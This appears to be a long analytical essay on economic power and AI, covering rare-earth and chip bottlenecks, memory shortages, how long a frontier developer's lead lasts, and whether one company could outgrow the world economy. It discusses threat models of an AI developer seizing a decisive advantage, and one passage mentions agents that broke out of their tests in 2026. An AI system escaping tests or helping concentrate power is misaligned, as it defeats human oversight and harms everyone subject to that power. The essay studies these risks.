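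*Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a ton in Europe and $9,144 in China. At the Chinese price, 333 tons would cost about $3 million. That trade is too small to show up in the national accounts, so measures such as revenue or share of GDP would miss this kind of power. China also does not earn the price difference on yttrium that it does not export. Much of the gain goes to holders of stocks outside China, and a metals specialist quoted by Kern described sellers suddenly remembering that they had a hundred tons. Owners of silver responded to the Hunts in the same way.

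The damage from a full cut-off is uncertain. The IEA's figure of $6.5 trillion a year is the output of industries outside China that would be at risk, not a forecast of their losses. Some would find stocks, redesign motors or accept worse magnets, as oil users adjusted when the Strait of Hormuz closed.

New supply is slow to arrive. The Australian company Lynas does not expect to produce yttrium until 2028. Asia Financial's *China Holds 'Heavy' Cards in High Stakes Rare Earth Power Play* reports that Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, a consultancy, forecast that the West would depend on China for 91% of its heavy rare earths in 2030, down from 99% in 2024. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* estimates that in 2035, refineries planned outside the leading producer would handle only about two-thirds of the expected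 mine output, and magnet plants a third.

One reason is that the risk of lower prices deters investors as much as high prices attract them. Molycorp reopened a Californian mine after China restricted supply in 2010, but prices fell and the company went bankrupt in 2015. To prevent this from happening again, the Pentagon promised the mine's present owner, MP Materials, at least $110 a kilogram for its main product, a mixture of neodymium and praseodymium. The market price was $63 when the company announced the deal in July 2025 and had reached $123 by February 2026, according to Realtid's *Kina har järngrepp om metallerna*, a Swedish report. By the third quarter, prices outside China had fallen below $110 again. Private rivals might have given up at that point, but a government can keep paying, so supply outside China is more responsive than it would be if left to the market.

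### Chips and export controls

The supply chain for AI chips has several successive bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and both depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on a chip. They fire a laser at some 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce very short-wavelength light, and focus it with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. ASML worked on the method for about two decades before chipmakers began using it for mass production around 2019.

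Nvidia's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after the cost of the goods, was 75% in its 2025 financial year. If the formula held exactly, with a market elasticity of 1 and Nvidia's recent market share of 83%, that margin would imply a rivals' supply elasticity of only about 0.6. This estimate is crude, because the gross margin also has to cover research spending and nobody knows the market elasticity. But a low supply elasticity is plausible, because a rival with an equally good design still has to wait for the same TSMC production lines and the same memory.

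Each company in the chain can also hurt the others. Nvidia has no chip factories, TSMC could not keep its lead without new machines from ASML, and ASML needs Zeiss. A firm that tried to take all the profit, or to dictate to the rest, would threaten companies it needs.

Governments have more freedom to use these bottlenecks than the firms do. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the licence since 2019. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, provided Nvidia paid a quarter of the proceeds to the US government. By mid-May 2026 none had reached the ten approved Chinese buyers, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026).

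A supplier has little power over a customer who is willing to pay a lot more to become independent. In 2025, China banned its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from a high of 95% to about zero. The ban makes AI more expensive for Chinese companies now, but it guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers, which need large orders to improve.

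A seller also loses control of a chip once it is sold, whereas a company that rents out computing power can cut off a customer at any time. Renting creates a different gap in export controls, because Chinese firms can use chips in foreign data centres without importing them. In November 2026 the United States therefore began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempting companies headquartered in America, as Head Topics reported in *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip Curbs*. China threatened countermeasures. Each government is restrained mainly by the other's control of a bottleneck. China could bring back the rare-earth controls, but an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* warned that this would wreck the truce.

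A full Chinese substitute still looks some years away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Trump seems to see the controls as a way to keep a lead rather than a permanent barrier. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

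Two or five years is short compared with Standard Oil's three decades, but it may be long enough to matter if AI is improving quickly, since a group could use a temporary hold on chips to gain something more durable. Chips could also affect more trades than oil or diamonds did. Kerosene was used to light lamps, whereas AI chips may come to do much of the work in every office, and whoever allocates them would then decide which firms have access to that labor. In *The AI Regime*, Massimo Moggi (2026) argues that concentration is built into the technology, because progress has come from ever larger computing systems, and the companies that own those systems gain the revenue and experience to build the next ones. This explains well why a leader might keep its share, but the argument is theoretical and concerns a handful of large corporations that also compete with one another. Whether one AI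 developer could pull away from the rest is a separate question.

### The memory shortage

AI chips are useless without fast memory. They need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking chips of DRAM, the usual kind of working memory. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with the South Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix, and reports soon spread that OpenAI had secured 40% of the world's DRAM.

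OpenAI (2025) announced that two memory manufacturers planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts several hundred chips. The announcement contained no price, delivery date or promise to buy. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM output*, based the 40% on a comparison of the target with world capacity of about 2.07 million wafers a month in 2025. A South Korean presidential adviser said that the 900,000 figure was for 2029, according to Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional*. In February 2026 the two manufacturers together could make only about 1.3 million wafers a month for all their customers.

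Reported deliveries are far smaller. In March 2026 a Korean newspaper wrote that Samsung planned to supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM for OpenAI's first processor in the second half of the year, as Business Day relayed in *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI's first in-house AI processor* (2026). Samsung declined to comment. Assuming a wafer yields 350 good chips of 24 gigabits each, that is about 16,000 wafers a month, or 2% of the widely reported figure. OpenAI's total consumption is larger because it also uses memory inside processors that it buys or rents from others, but it had not cornered the market. It had only a statement of intentions, whereas the Hunts held bullion and enforceable contracts.

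According to Contrary Research, the announcement still helped push prices up because buyers of every kind of memory expected less to be left for them. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron decided to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

The sellers hold the stronger position. Samsung and SK Hynix took about 64% of DRAM revenue and about 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung to try and secure more RAM*. Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, and SK Hynix has committed almost all its output through 2029. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited both companies at the end of October 2026 but left without announcing a new supply agreement. His trip suggests that OpenAI had not really secured 40% of the world's memory.

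Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM for data centers* reports an estimate that memory supply in 2026 will fall only 1–2% short of demand, and a forecast that DRAM revenue will rise by 177% this year, to about $416 billion. A small shortage can raise prices sharply when buyers would rather pay more than leave an expensive data centre idle and no manufacturer can quickly make more memory. Micron has warned that the shortage could last into 2028, and the chairman of SK Group has mentioned 2030. Shortages of other inputs, such as electricity, may limit demand before then, because a data centre without power cannot use extra memory.

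Samsung is also moving 60–70% of its capacity to five-year contracts with minimum prices and large advance payments. These contracts pay for new factories, which should eventually relieve the shortage. But they also commit customers whom a new manufacturer would need, which delays the competition that normally follows high prices.

Competition between the existing manufacturers is the main check on them, and it has failed before. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. The shortage has already spread to laptops and phones, because the same factories make their memory, but the manufacturers have not gained control of those markets. Samsung would have the best opportunity to do so, since it makes phones and also sells memory to competing phone makers.

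## Whether one developer's lead in AI would last

Most accounts of a company that comes to dominate the world economy begin with a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Tom Davidson sketches one in an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A company becomes the first to automate AI research, which gives it a burst of progress. It then protects its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or even sabotaging its rivals. For some months or years it controls nearly all the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. It has to use that time to acquire factories and machines, because its advantage ends when another company catches up. Davidson thinks this scenario is unlikely but surprisingly plausible, and its plausibility depends largely on how long a lead in AI would last.

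### The case for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split that quantity into Q1 and Q2, then

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

A natural monopoly usually arises when fixed costs are high but each additional customer costs little to serve, as on a railway. Training a frontier model is expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap, so the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may be a natural monopoly too. They also describe a feedback effect in which a popular model generates more user data, which improves the model and attracts more users.

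Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra expect the market for the most advanced models to become extremely concentrated, according to *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of their study. They cite estimates that Google's Gemini cost $650 million to train and that the cost of the most advanced models doubles every six months. Latecomers also have less free data to use. An estimated 79% of major American news sites had blocked OpenAI from collecting their pages, while Google, Microsoft and Meta own huge private stores of data.

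Korinek and Vipra add that AI developers have growing reasons to combine with the companies that supply their chips and data, and with those that sell products built on AI. They want competition authorities to examine such deals closely. If AI becomes an essential service like electricity, they would bar a monopoly provider from arbitrarily choosing who gets access. They also warn that a monopolist might become powerful enough to write its own regulations.

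### Cheap followers

Replying to Narechania and Sitaraman, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a high fixed cost matters less in a large market. They use figures of $1 billion for training a model, $5 billion for running it for customers, and more than $10 billion for revenue. One company could then serve the market for $6 billion. If a second company trained its own model and took half the customers, the total cost would rise to $7 billion. The market would still meet the definition of a natural monopoly, but the total cost would be only 17% higher, and customers might happily pay the difference for a choice of suppliers.

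The fixed cost is higher than $1 billion, however, because that figure covers only a single training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. If research raised the fixed cost to $10 billion, a second company would raise the total cost by two-thirds.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers pay much less than leaders. Better techniques halve the cost of training a model of given quality about every eight months. In addition, a model's error falls only slowly as computing power rises, in proportion to C^(−b), where C is the computing power used in training. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found b to be about 0.05, so a company with a tenth of the computing power would have an error only 12% higher. (This is error in predicting text,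 and a small difference there can separate a model that finishes a job from one that doesn't.)

Goldstein and Salib's main example is GPT-4, which cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a better model, V3, with a reported training cost of just over $5 million. This was about 21 months after GPT-4's release, though Goldstein and Salib describe it as a year. The $5 million also leaves out DeepSeek's research, but they reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research as well.

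These falling costs can be combined with the rising costs that Korinek and Vipra describe. If the leader's training cost doubles every six months and the cost of matching any given model halves every eight, a company that stays L months behind must spend

share of the leader's current cost = 2^(−L/6) × 2^(−L/8)

A company four months behind the leader needs to spend 45% as much as the leader, and a company a year behind needs to spend 9% as much. But a follower's costs also double every six months if it is to stay the same distance behind, so the number of companies that can afford to follow may shrink, even though following always costs less than leading. The growth rates behind these percentages were estimated before 2025, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

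Goldstein and Salib answer that AI companies no longer depend on user data. The main way to improve a model is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Progress therefore depends on engineers building good sets of problems. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began flattering users. Goldstein and Salib concede that data from people could matter again for skills such as an electrician's, which a model can't easily practise in a simulation. Such data may already matter for office work if, as Hadfield and Koh suggest, the work that AI agents do for customers produces data for training better agents.

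Customers also want different things from a model, and one person may prefer one company's model for writing code and another's for mathematics, and pay for both. In 2017, Google looked like the obvious future monopolist. It had the money, the computers and the transformer, a new design on which nearly all language models now depend, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

Goldstein and Salib are persuasive about fixed costs and user data, but they do not discuss AI that speeds up AI research, which is how Davidson's company gets its lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this speedup as a wildcard. A leading developer can use more copies of better models for its own research than its competitors can. Epoch thinks the gains are perhaps noticeable now and will probably become much larger within a few years. The leader's advantage could then grow even if every company's share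 of computing power stayed the same.

Developers would still be powerful if they had to compete. In one scenario from Goldstein and Salib, four AI companies in 2045 have automated about 6% of a world economy much larger than today's. Each earns $10 trillion in revenue but keeps only 1% as profit, because competition holds prices down. These companies could not overcharge anyone, but much of the world's work would stop if they switched off their systems.

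### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By mid-2026 the top model had changed 17 more times, and the median model had stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That count includes companies replacing their own models. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, one OpenAI model replaced another in two of the four changes between o1-mini in September 2024 and o3-pro in 2025. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023.

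The leading developers have all been American, and most do not let customers download their models. Many of the best open-weight models, whose weights (numerical parameters) anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Epoch has measured how far various groups of models trail the leading models.

| Models compared with the frontier | Typical lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
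| Best open-weight models, computer security, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models, understanding photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Chinese models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months |
| Models that run on a home computer's graphics card, August 2025 | a year or less |

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are four months behind, with a gap of 8 points on its index. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, so the gap has not closed since then. But the best open-weight models have become good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that recent ones can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

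*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, explains that all these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's present level. The frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since late 2024. An open-weight developer improving at that rate would need nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

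### Who has the chips

Computing power is much more concentrated than the lead in AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta has about 10% of the total, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft must have less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs gave them. Chinese companies own just over 5%.

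Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. No developer was then close to holding most of the chips, as the company Davidson describes would.

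The leading developers' share of the world's computing power could rise sharply within a few years. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold each year, while the world total has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the total and kept up that pace, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch offers this as an illustration and doubts that anyone could build chips and data centres fast enough to sustain such growth for long after that.

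A developer that rents computing power also depends on its suppliers, some of which are its competitors. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic and sells a rival model. Elon Musk's xAI agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic a whole data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. Such deals are worrying because they show that rivals will help a leader if it pays enough. But a supplier can raise the price when a contract ends or take back the chips, so a developer would find it hard to hoard computing power without the consent of a few much larger companies.

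### Copying and restricted release

Epoch examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close behind. These companies invent some techniques of their own, though the leaders can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. They also reproduce published breakthroughs. A small academic team came close to rebuilding AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced a model that reasons step by step, several companies had their own within months. But leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers release open-weight models.

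Epoch thinks distillation probably helps followers most. The term is now used loosely to mean training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 94% on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97%, and 62% on hard science questions, where R1 scored 72%. A much smaller distilled model still scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models.

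Distillation works only if the follower can use the leader's model. Epoch suggested in April 2026 that leaders might keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, and some now partly do so. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Google restricted early access to its Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). In October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers written by a model that nobody outside the company could use, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

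Companies restrict access to their models partly to prevent misuse, but the restrictions also deprive competitors of outputs for distillation. Published lags compare only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that keeps its best model in-house may be further ahead than the index indicates. However, that developer gives up sales that could pay for its next model.

### German factories, American AI

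The worry that a leader could outgrow everyone else depends on its inventions not spreading abroad. Davidson considers several objections and finds technological diffusion the most convincing. A leader has to make discoveries, whereas the countries behind it can copy them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Even OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, with a graph of results, made the method easier to reproduce. Selling robots or access to AI abroad would give foreigners more to copy.

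Blocking all this would take a large government effort. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell abroad, and their government would have to forbid many profitable sales, making its own citizens poorer to gain a larger share of the world economy. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, but he thinks a small group that had staged a coup might accept that loss, as might a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

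He uses Germany to illustrate the pull towards trade. Suppose American companies have AI that can design excellent robots. Building them requires workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI therefore instructs German workers on how to use existing German factories. If there is only one American AI company, it can charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains, but if several compete, the German owners might keep most of them. Either way, the robots start out in Germany and build the next generation of robots there. An American ban on selling this guidance would cost the AI companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese suppliers.

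Davidson leaves open the possibility that American companies would use their profits to buy the German factories, or instruct their AI not to help anyone copy the new technology. A single company could also prevent diffusion more easily than a country could, because it wouldn't have to stop hundreds of independent firms from selling.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that leaks and copying happen at human speed. If AI made one country's progress a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of progress at the ordinary rate. By the time German engineers had spent a year learning how to build an American robot, it would be long obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems had replaced the human researchers, because no employee would know the secrets well enough to sell them or take them to a competitor. He compared factories on German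 soil to the railways and plantations that European empires built in their colonies, which did not give the local people control.

Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, which would speed up copying as much as invention. He also thought that sales and publications spread more technology than spying does. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would speed up if both sides had similar AI, but expected followers to be too far behind when it mattered. They disagree mainly about how good the second-best AI would be during the leader's burst of progress, and how long that burst would last. Davidson came to think that a company could outgrow the world more easily than he first estimated, though he would still bet against it.

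Followers have recently stayed within months of the leader, which supports Davidson. But that was while people did most of the research, changed jobs and published papers, and Kokotajlo's argument is about what happens when they no longer do. His claim about leaks also requires AI systems to keep secrets reliably. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 suggest that a developer could not yet rely on AI systems to do this.

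### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that a lead in AI would quickly turn into economic power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that people and organisations change slowly even when a technology improves fast. For example, factories gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

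Slow adoption initially gives rivals time to catch up. If a hospital takes three years to test and install an AI system, a developer with a four-month lead gains very little, because its competitors will offer something as good before the hospital has finished. Once the system is in place, slowness to change helps the supplier, because the hospital has trained its staff and connected its records, and may keep paying for a product that is no longer the best. Slow adoption also protects established companies outside AI. A bank with licences and millions of depositors can wait until several developers sell what it needs at a low price.

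However, a developer can use AI in its own research even if customers are slow to adopt it. Slow adoption would reduce the revenue that pays for the developer's chips, but it wouldn't prevent the burst of internal progress that Davidson and Kokotajlo discuss. If the developer still needed other companies' factories and staff, slow adoption would also make it harder to turn that progress into goods.

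### Spreading use and spreading control

Buterin's distinction between using a product and controlling it applies to the German factory. If the factory rents its AI, Germans get the robots, but the American supplier can raise the price, refuse certain tasks or end the service. If the factory runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody can withdraw the model, and the factory's engineers can alter it. They still may not be able to make the next model, which would take research skills and many chips. Diffusion can therefore look complete in figures on AI use while a few suppliers keep control.

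In *Balance of Power*, Buterin wants governments to force more diffusion of control. He points to existing measures that have this effect:

- The European Union requires phones to use a common charging port, which makes it harder to lock customers into one maker's accessories.
- Bans on non-compete agreements let employees take their skills to a rival.
- Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes software built on shared code to share the new code too.

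He also suggests a tax that rises with how proprietary a product is and falls to zero if its maker shares the technology. He favours adversarial interoperability, which means making products that work with another company's product without its permission, as independent repairers and makers of printer ink do.

Of these measures, freedom to change jobs is the easiest to defend for AI. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has long refused to enforce most non-compete agreements. Common interfaces would make it easier for the hospital above to change suppliers. A right to train on a competitor's outputs would help followers more, but it would also give leaders another reason to withhold their best models. So would the tax, because it applies to what a company sells and not to models it uses only internally. None of these measures would give followers more chips, which Epoch considers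 the biggest factor in who can compete.

Forced sharing could also discourage investment. Goldstein and Salib think today's market may be close to ideal for innovation, because a leader earns high profits for a few months before competitors erode them. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may see less harm in reducing those profits.

The more serious objection to open-weight models is misuse. The Firefox browser publishes the code that fixes a security flaw before most users receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, and it worked out how to attack people who still had the old version. The attacks worked on six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*. A company can monitor or ban customers who do this with a rented model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

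Buterin proposes spreading defensive technology at the same time, such as more secure software and better protection against disease. For Firefox, that could mean delivering updates faster. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in computer security, which gives defenders some time to prepare. But a defence that takes years to build, such as cleaner air in every public building, may arrive long after the dangerous model.

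A few independent developers with similar models may be enough to prevent a monopoly, whereas the risk of misuse grows with every person who has access to the most dangerous capabilities. Governments could therefore require free movement of staff and common interfaces throughout the industry, but limit the sharing of hacking or biological capabilities to several vetted organisations. The choice would need care, because those chosen could collude, as the memory manufacturers did on prices, and a government could license only its friends.

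## The time it takes to build physical capital

A developer that kept its lead in AI would still own very few of the world's factories, mines, power stations and vehicles. This physical capital takes months or years to build. Whether the leader could come to own most of it depends on how fast it builds compared with everyone else. In August 2025 Tom Davidson analyzed this race for Forethought, first for a country and then for a single company. He argued that a country might win without attacking anyone, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

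### A lead that widens

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson expects this to end once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers. The new workers would raise output, which would pay for still more workers, so growth would keep speeding up. His simplest equation for this is

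Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01. At first they grow by 2% and 1% a year. After 25 years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the ratio has risen from two to three, and after 40 years it is six. After 49 years the larger country produces 100 and the smaller 1.96, so the smaller has under 2% of the total. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it must fail before then, but the gap is already very large by that time.

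### More than half the world

The equation treats each country as isolated, but countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, stopped trading in order to pull ahead, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

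Davidson thinks the United States could pass that mark. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, since a 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

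However, no country can make everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to reinvent EUV machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves the leader's share above half. Recovering would take about 1.6 doublings of output, which is 48 years at the recent pace of growth, 19 months if output doubled every year, and 11 days if it doubled every week. Very fast growth would thus make the losses from self-sufficiency short-lived. Davidson adds that the leader could withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that preserved its advantage.

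The example depends on everyone losing the same fraction of their output. If a leader with 55% of world output fell to a third of its former output while the others fell to half of theirs, its share would drop to 45%, and the others could outgrow it. A leader that relied on Dutch machines, Taiwanese chip factories and Chinese magnets might well lose a larger fraction than the others.

Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being outgrown later by part of their own bloc. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, so many might refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't face the problem because its government could stop a faction from breaking away. He still finds the spread of technology to followers the hardest objection to answer.

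His second argument is about space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest would have a far larger economy than any rival confined to this planet. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could seize much more than 60% of those resources. But a country that had already pulled far ahead could use them to make a temporary lead permanent.

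### One company against $400 trillion

A company starts from much further behind. Davidson supposes that his AI monopolist has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. Even spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would barely reduce the gap, so the company cannot buy a majority and must use its capital to build more. Reaching $400 trillion takes 8.6 doublings, and nine would give it $512 trillion. If its monopoly lasts another nine months, its capital has to double every month.

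Davidson thought this was unlikely because he estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AGI existed. He later added that he had wrongly based this estimate on the first AGI. By the time a company had such a monopoly, automating AI research might already have produced a burst of progress that made its systems far more capable. Those systems might design machinery that copies itself much faster, so he came to find the company's success more plausible.

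His example holds the rest of the world still. The following extension, which is not in his essay, lets it grow too:

time to overtake = log2(400) / (1/Tc − 1/Tw)

Here Tc is the time the company's capital takes to double, and Tw is the same for everyone else's.

| Company doubles every | Others stand still | Others double every two years | Others double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 8.6 months | 9.0 months | 9.4 months |
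| 3 months | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 8.6 years |
| Year | 8.6 years | 17.3 years | Never |

If the company's capital doubles yearly, the outcome depends mainly on whether others can copy it, but if it doubles monthly, others' growth hardly matters. The initial investment matters less than one might expect, because starting with $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion saves only 3.3 doublings.

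The target may also be lower than $400 trillion. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* that most of America's roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets are in sectors such as housing, shops and health care, which would contribute little to rapid industrial growth. If only a quarter of the world's capital were useful for such growth, the company could overtake that quarter after 6.6 doublings.

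However, the company would be slower without existing firms' machines and skills, and those firms could demand a large share of the gains. ASML might prefer to wait six months and sell to the next developer. As Davidson says, governments would also have a strong reason to intervene, because factories on this scale could make weapons.

### Machines that build machines

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without human labor, and finally machines assemble products with atomic precision. The third phase is speculative, but economic statistics can provide some evidence about the second.

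In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder uses official tables of what each American industry buys from every other. He assumes that robots and computers replace all workers and that nothing else about production changes, then calculates which mix of 398 industries would grow fastest if they reinvested everything. Their capital would double in about 15 months, or in between ten and eleven months if the factories ran day and night. The 15-month figure is equivalent to $100 of machines and buildings producing $56 worth of new ones each year, after paying for materials and replacing whatever wears out, with continuous reinvestment.

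Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be no one to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of output and use much of the rest to replace existing capital. Robots would remove this labor constraint. Binder assumes a humanoid robot would cost $30,000. If it could replace workers costing $30 an hour around the clock, which no robot can do yet, it would pay for itself in six weeks.

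The estimate is fairly robust to the price of robots, though less so than Binder suggests. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in Binder's earlier figures such an increase lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

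These rates apply to an economy that already has the right industries, but ours makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. Part 2 of Binder's series models the shift to the right industries. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, but energy output, his best single measure of the economy's size, takes much longer because it is already large and power plants need so much capital. If people invested half of output and new capital took half a year to come into use, energy output would double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. With an investment rate of 30% and a one-year delay, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

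Starting with a small investment would delay this growth but not prevent it. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of output into an automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If they contribute 13% of output each year, the whole economy doubles in about five years. If they contribute 0.1%, which for the United States would be about $31 billion a year, it still doubles in about twelve years. A wealthy company could afford that, so lack of money is not much of a barrier once machines can reproduce without people, although the company would need to operate without interference for a decade.

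Monthly doubling is much harder to achieve because it leaves so little time for construction. A factory that takes six months to build ties up each dollar for about three months on average, because the builders spend the money gradually. If capital doubled every month, it would double three times during that wait, so only an eighth of the capital the company had paid for would be in operation. That eighth would have to produce new capital equal to its own value every five and a half days. Binder estimates that factories running around the clock would take about 15 months to do this. Davidson's original bet therefore looks safe for any technology resembling today's.

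*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that the doubling time could fall to between four and eight months even with methods that companies use now or have used before. A robot economy would not need office buildings. It could use cheap machines that wear out quickly, and older steelmaking methods that need more workers but less equipment.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder estimates how fast energy production could grow after decades of engineering. Large solar installations now take about a year to return the energy used to make them, and in his model an economy powered by them would take at least about 17 months to double. Panels and cables designed to last one year instead of 25 might return their energy in about ten days. Allowing for transport and the factories that make them, he gets a doubling time of ten days to a month. The design relies on solar cells that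 nobody yet makes at scale, and he accepts that robots and chips may be harder to multiply than panels. Still, the physics of energy does not seem to rule out the speed that Davidson's company needs.

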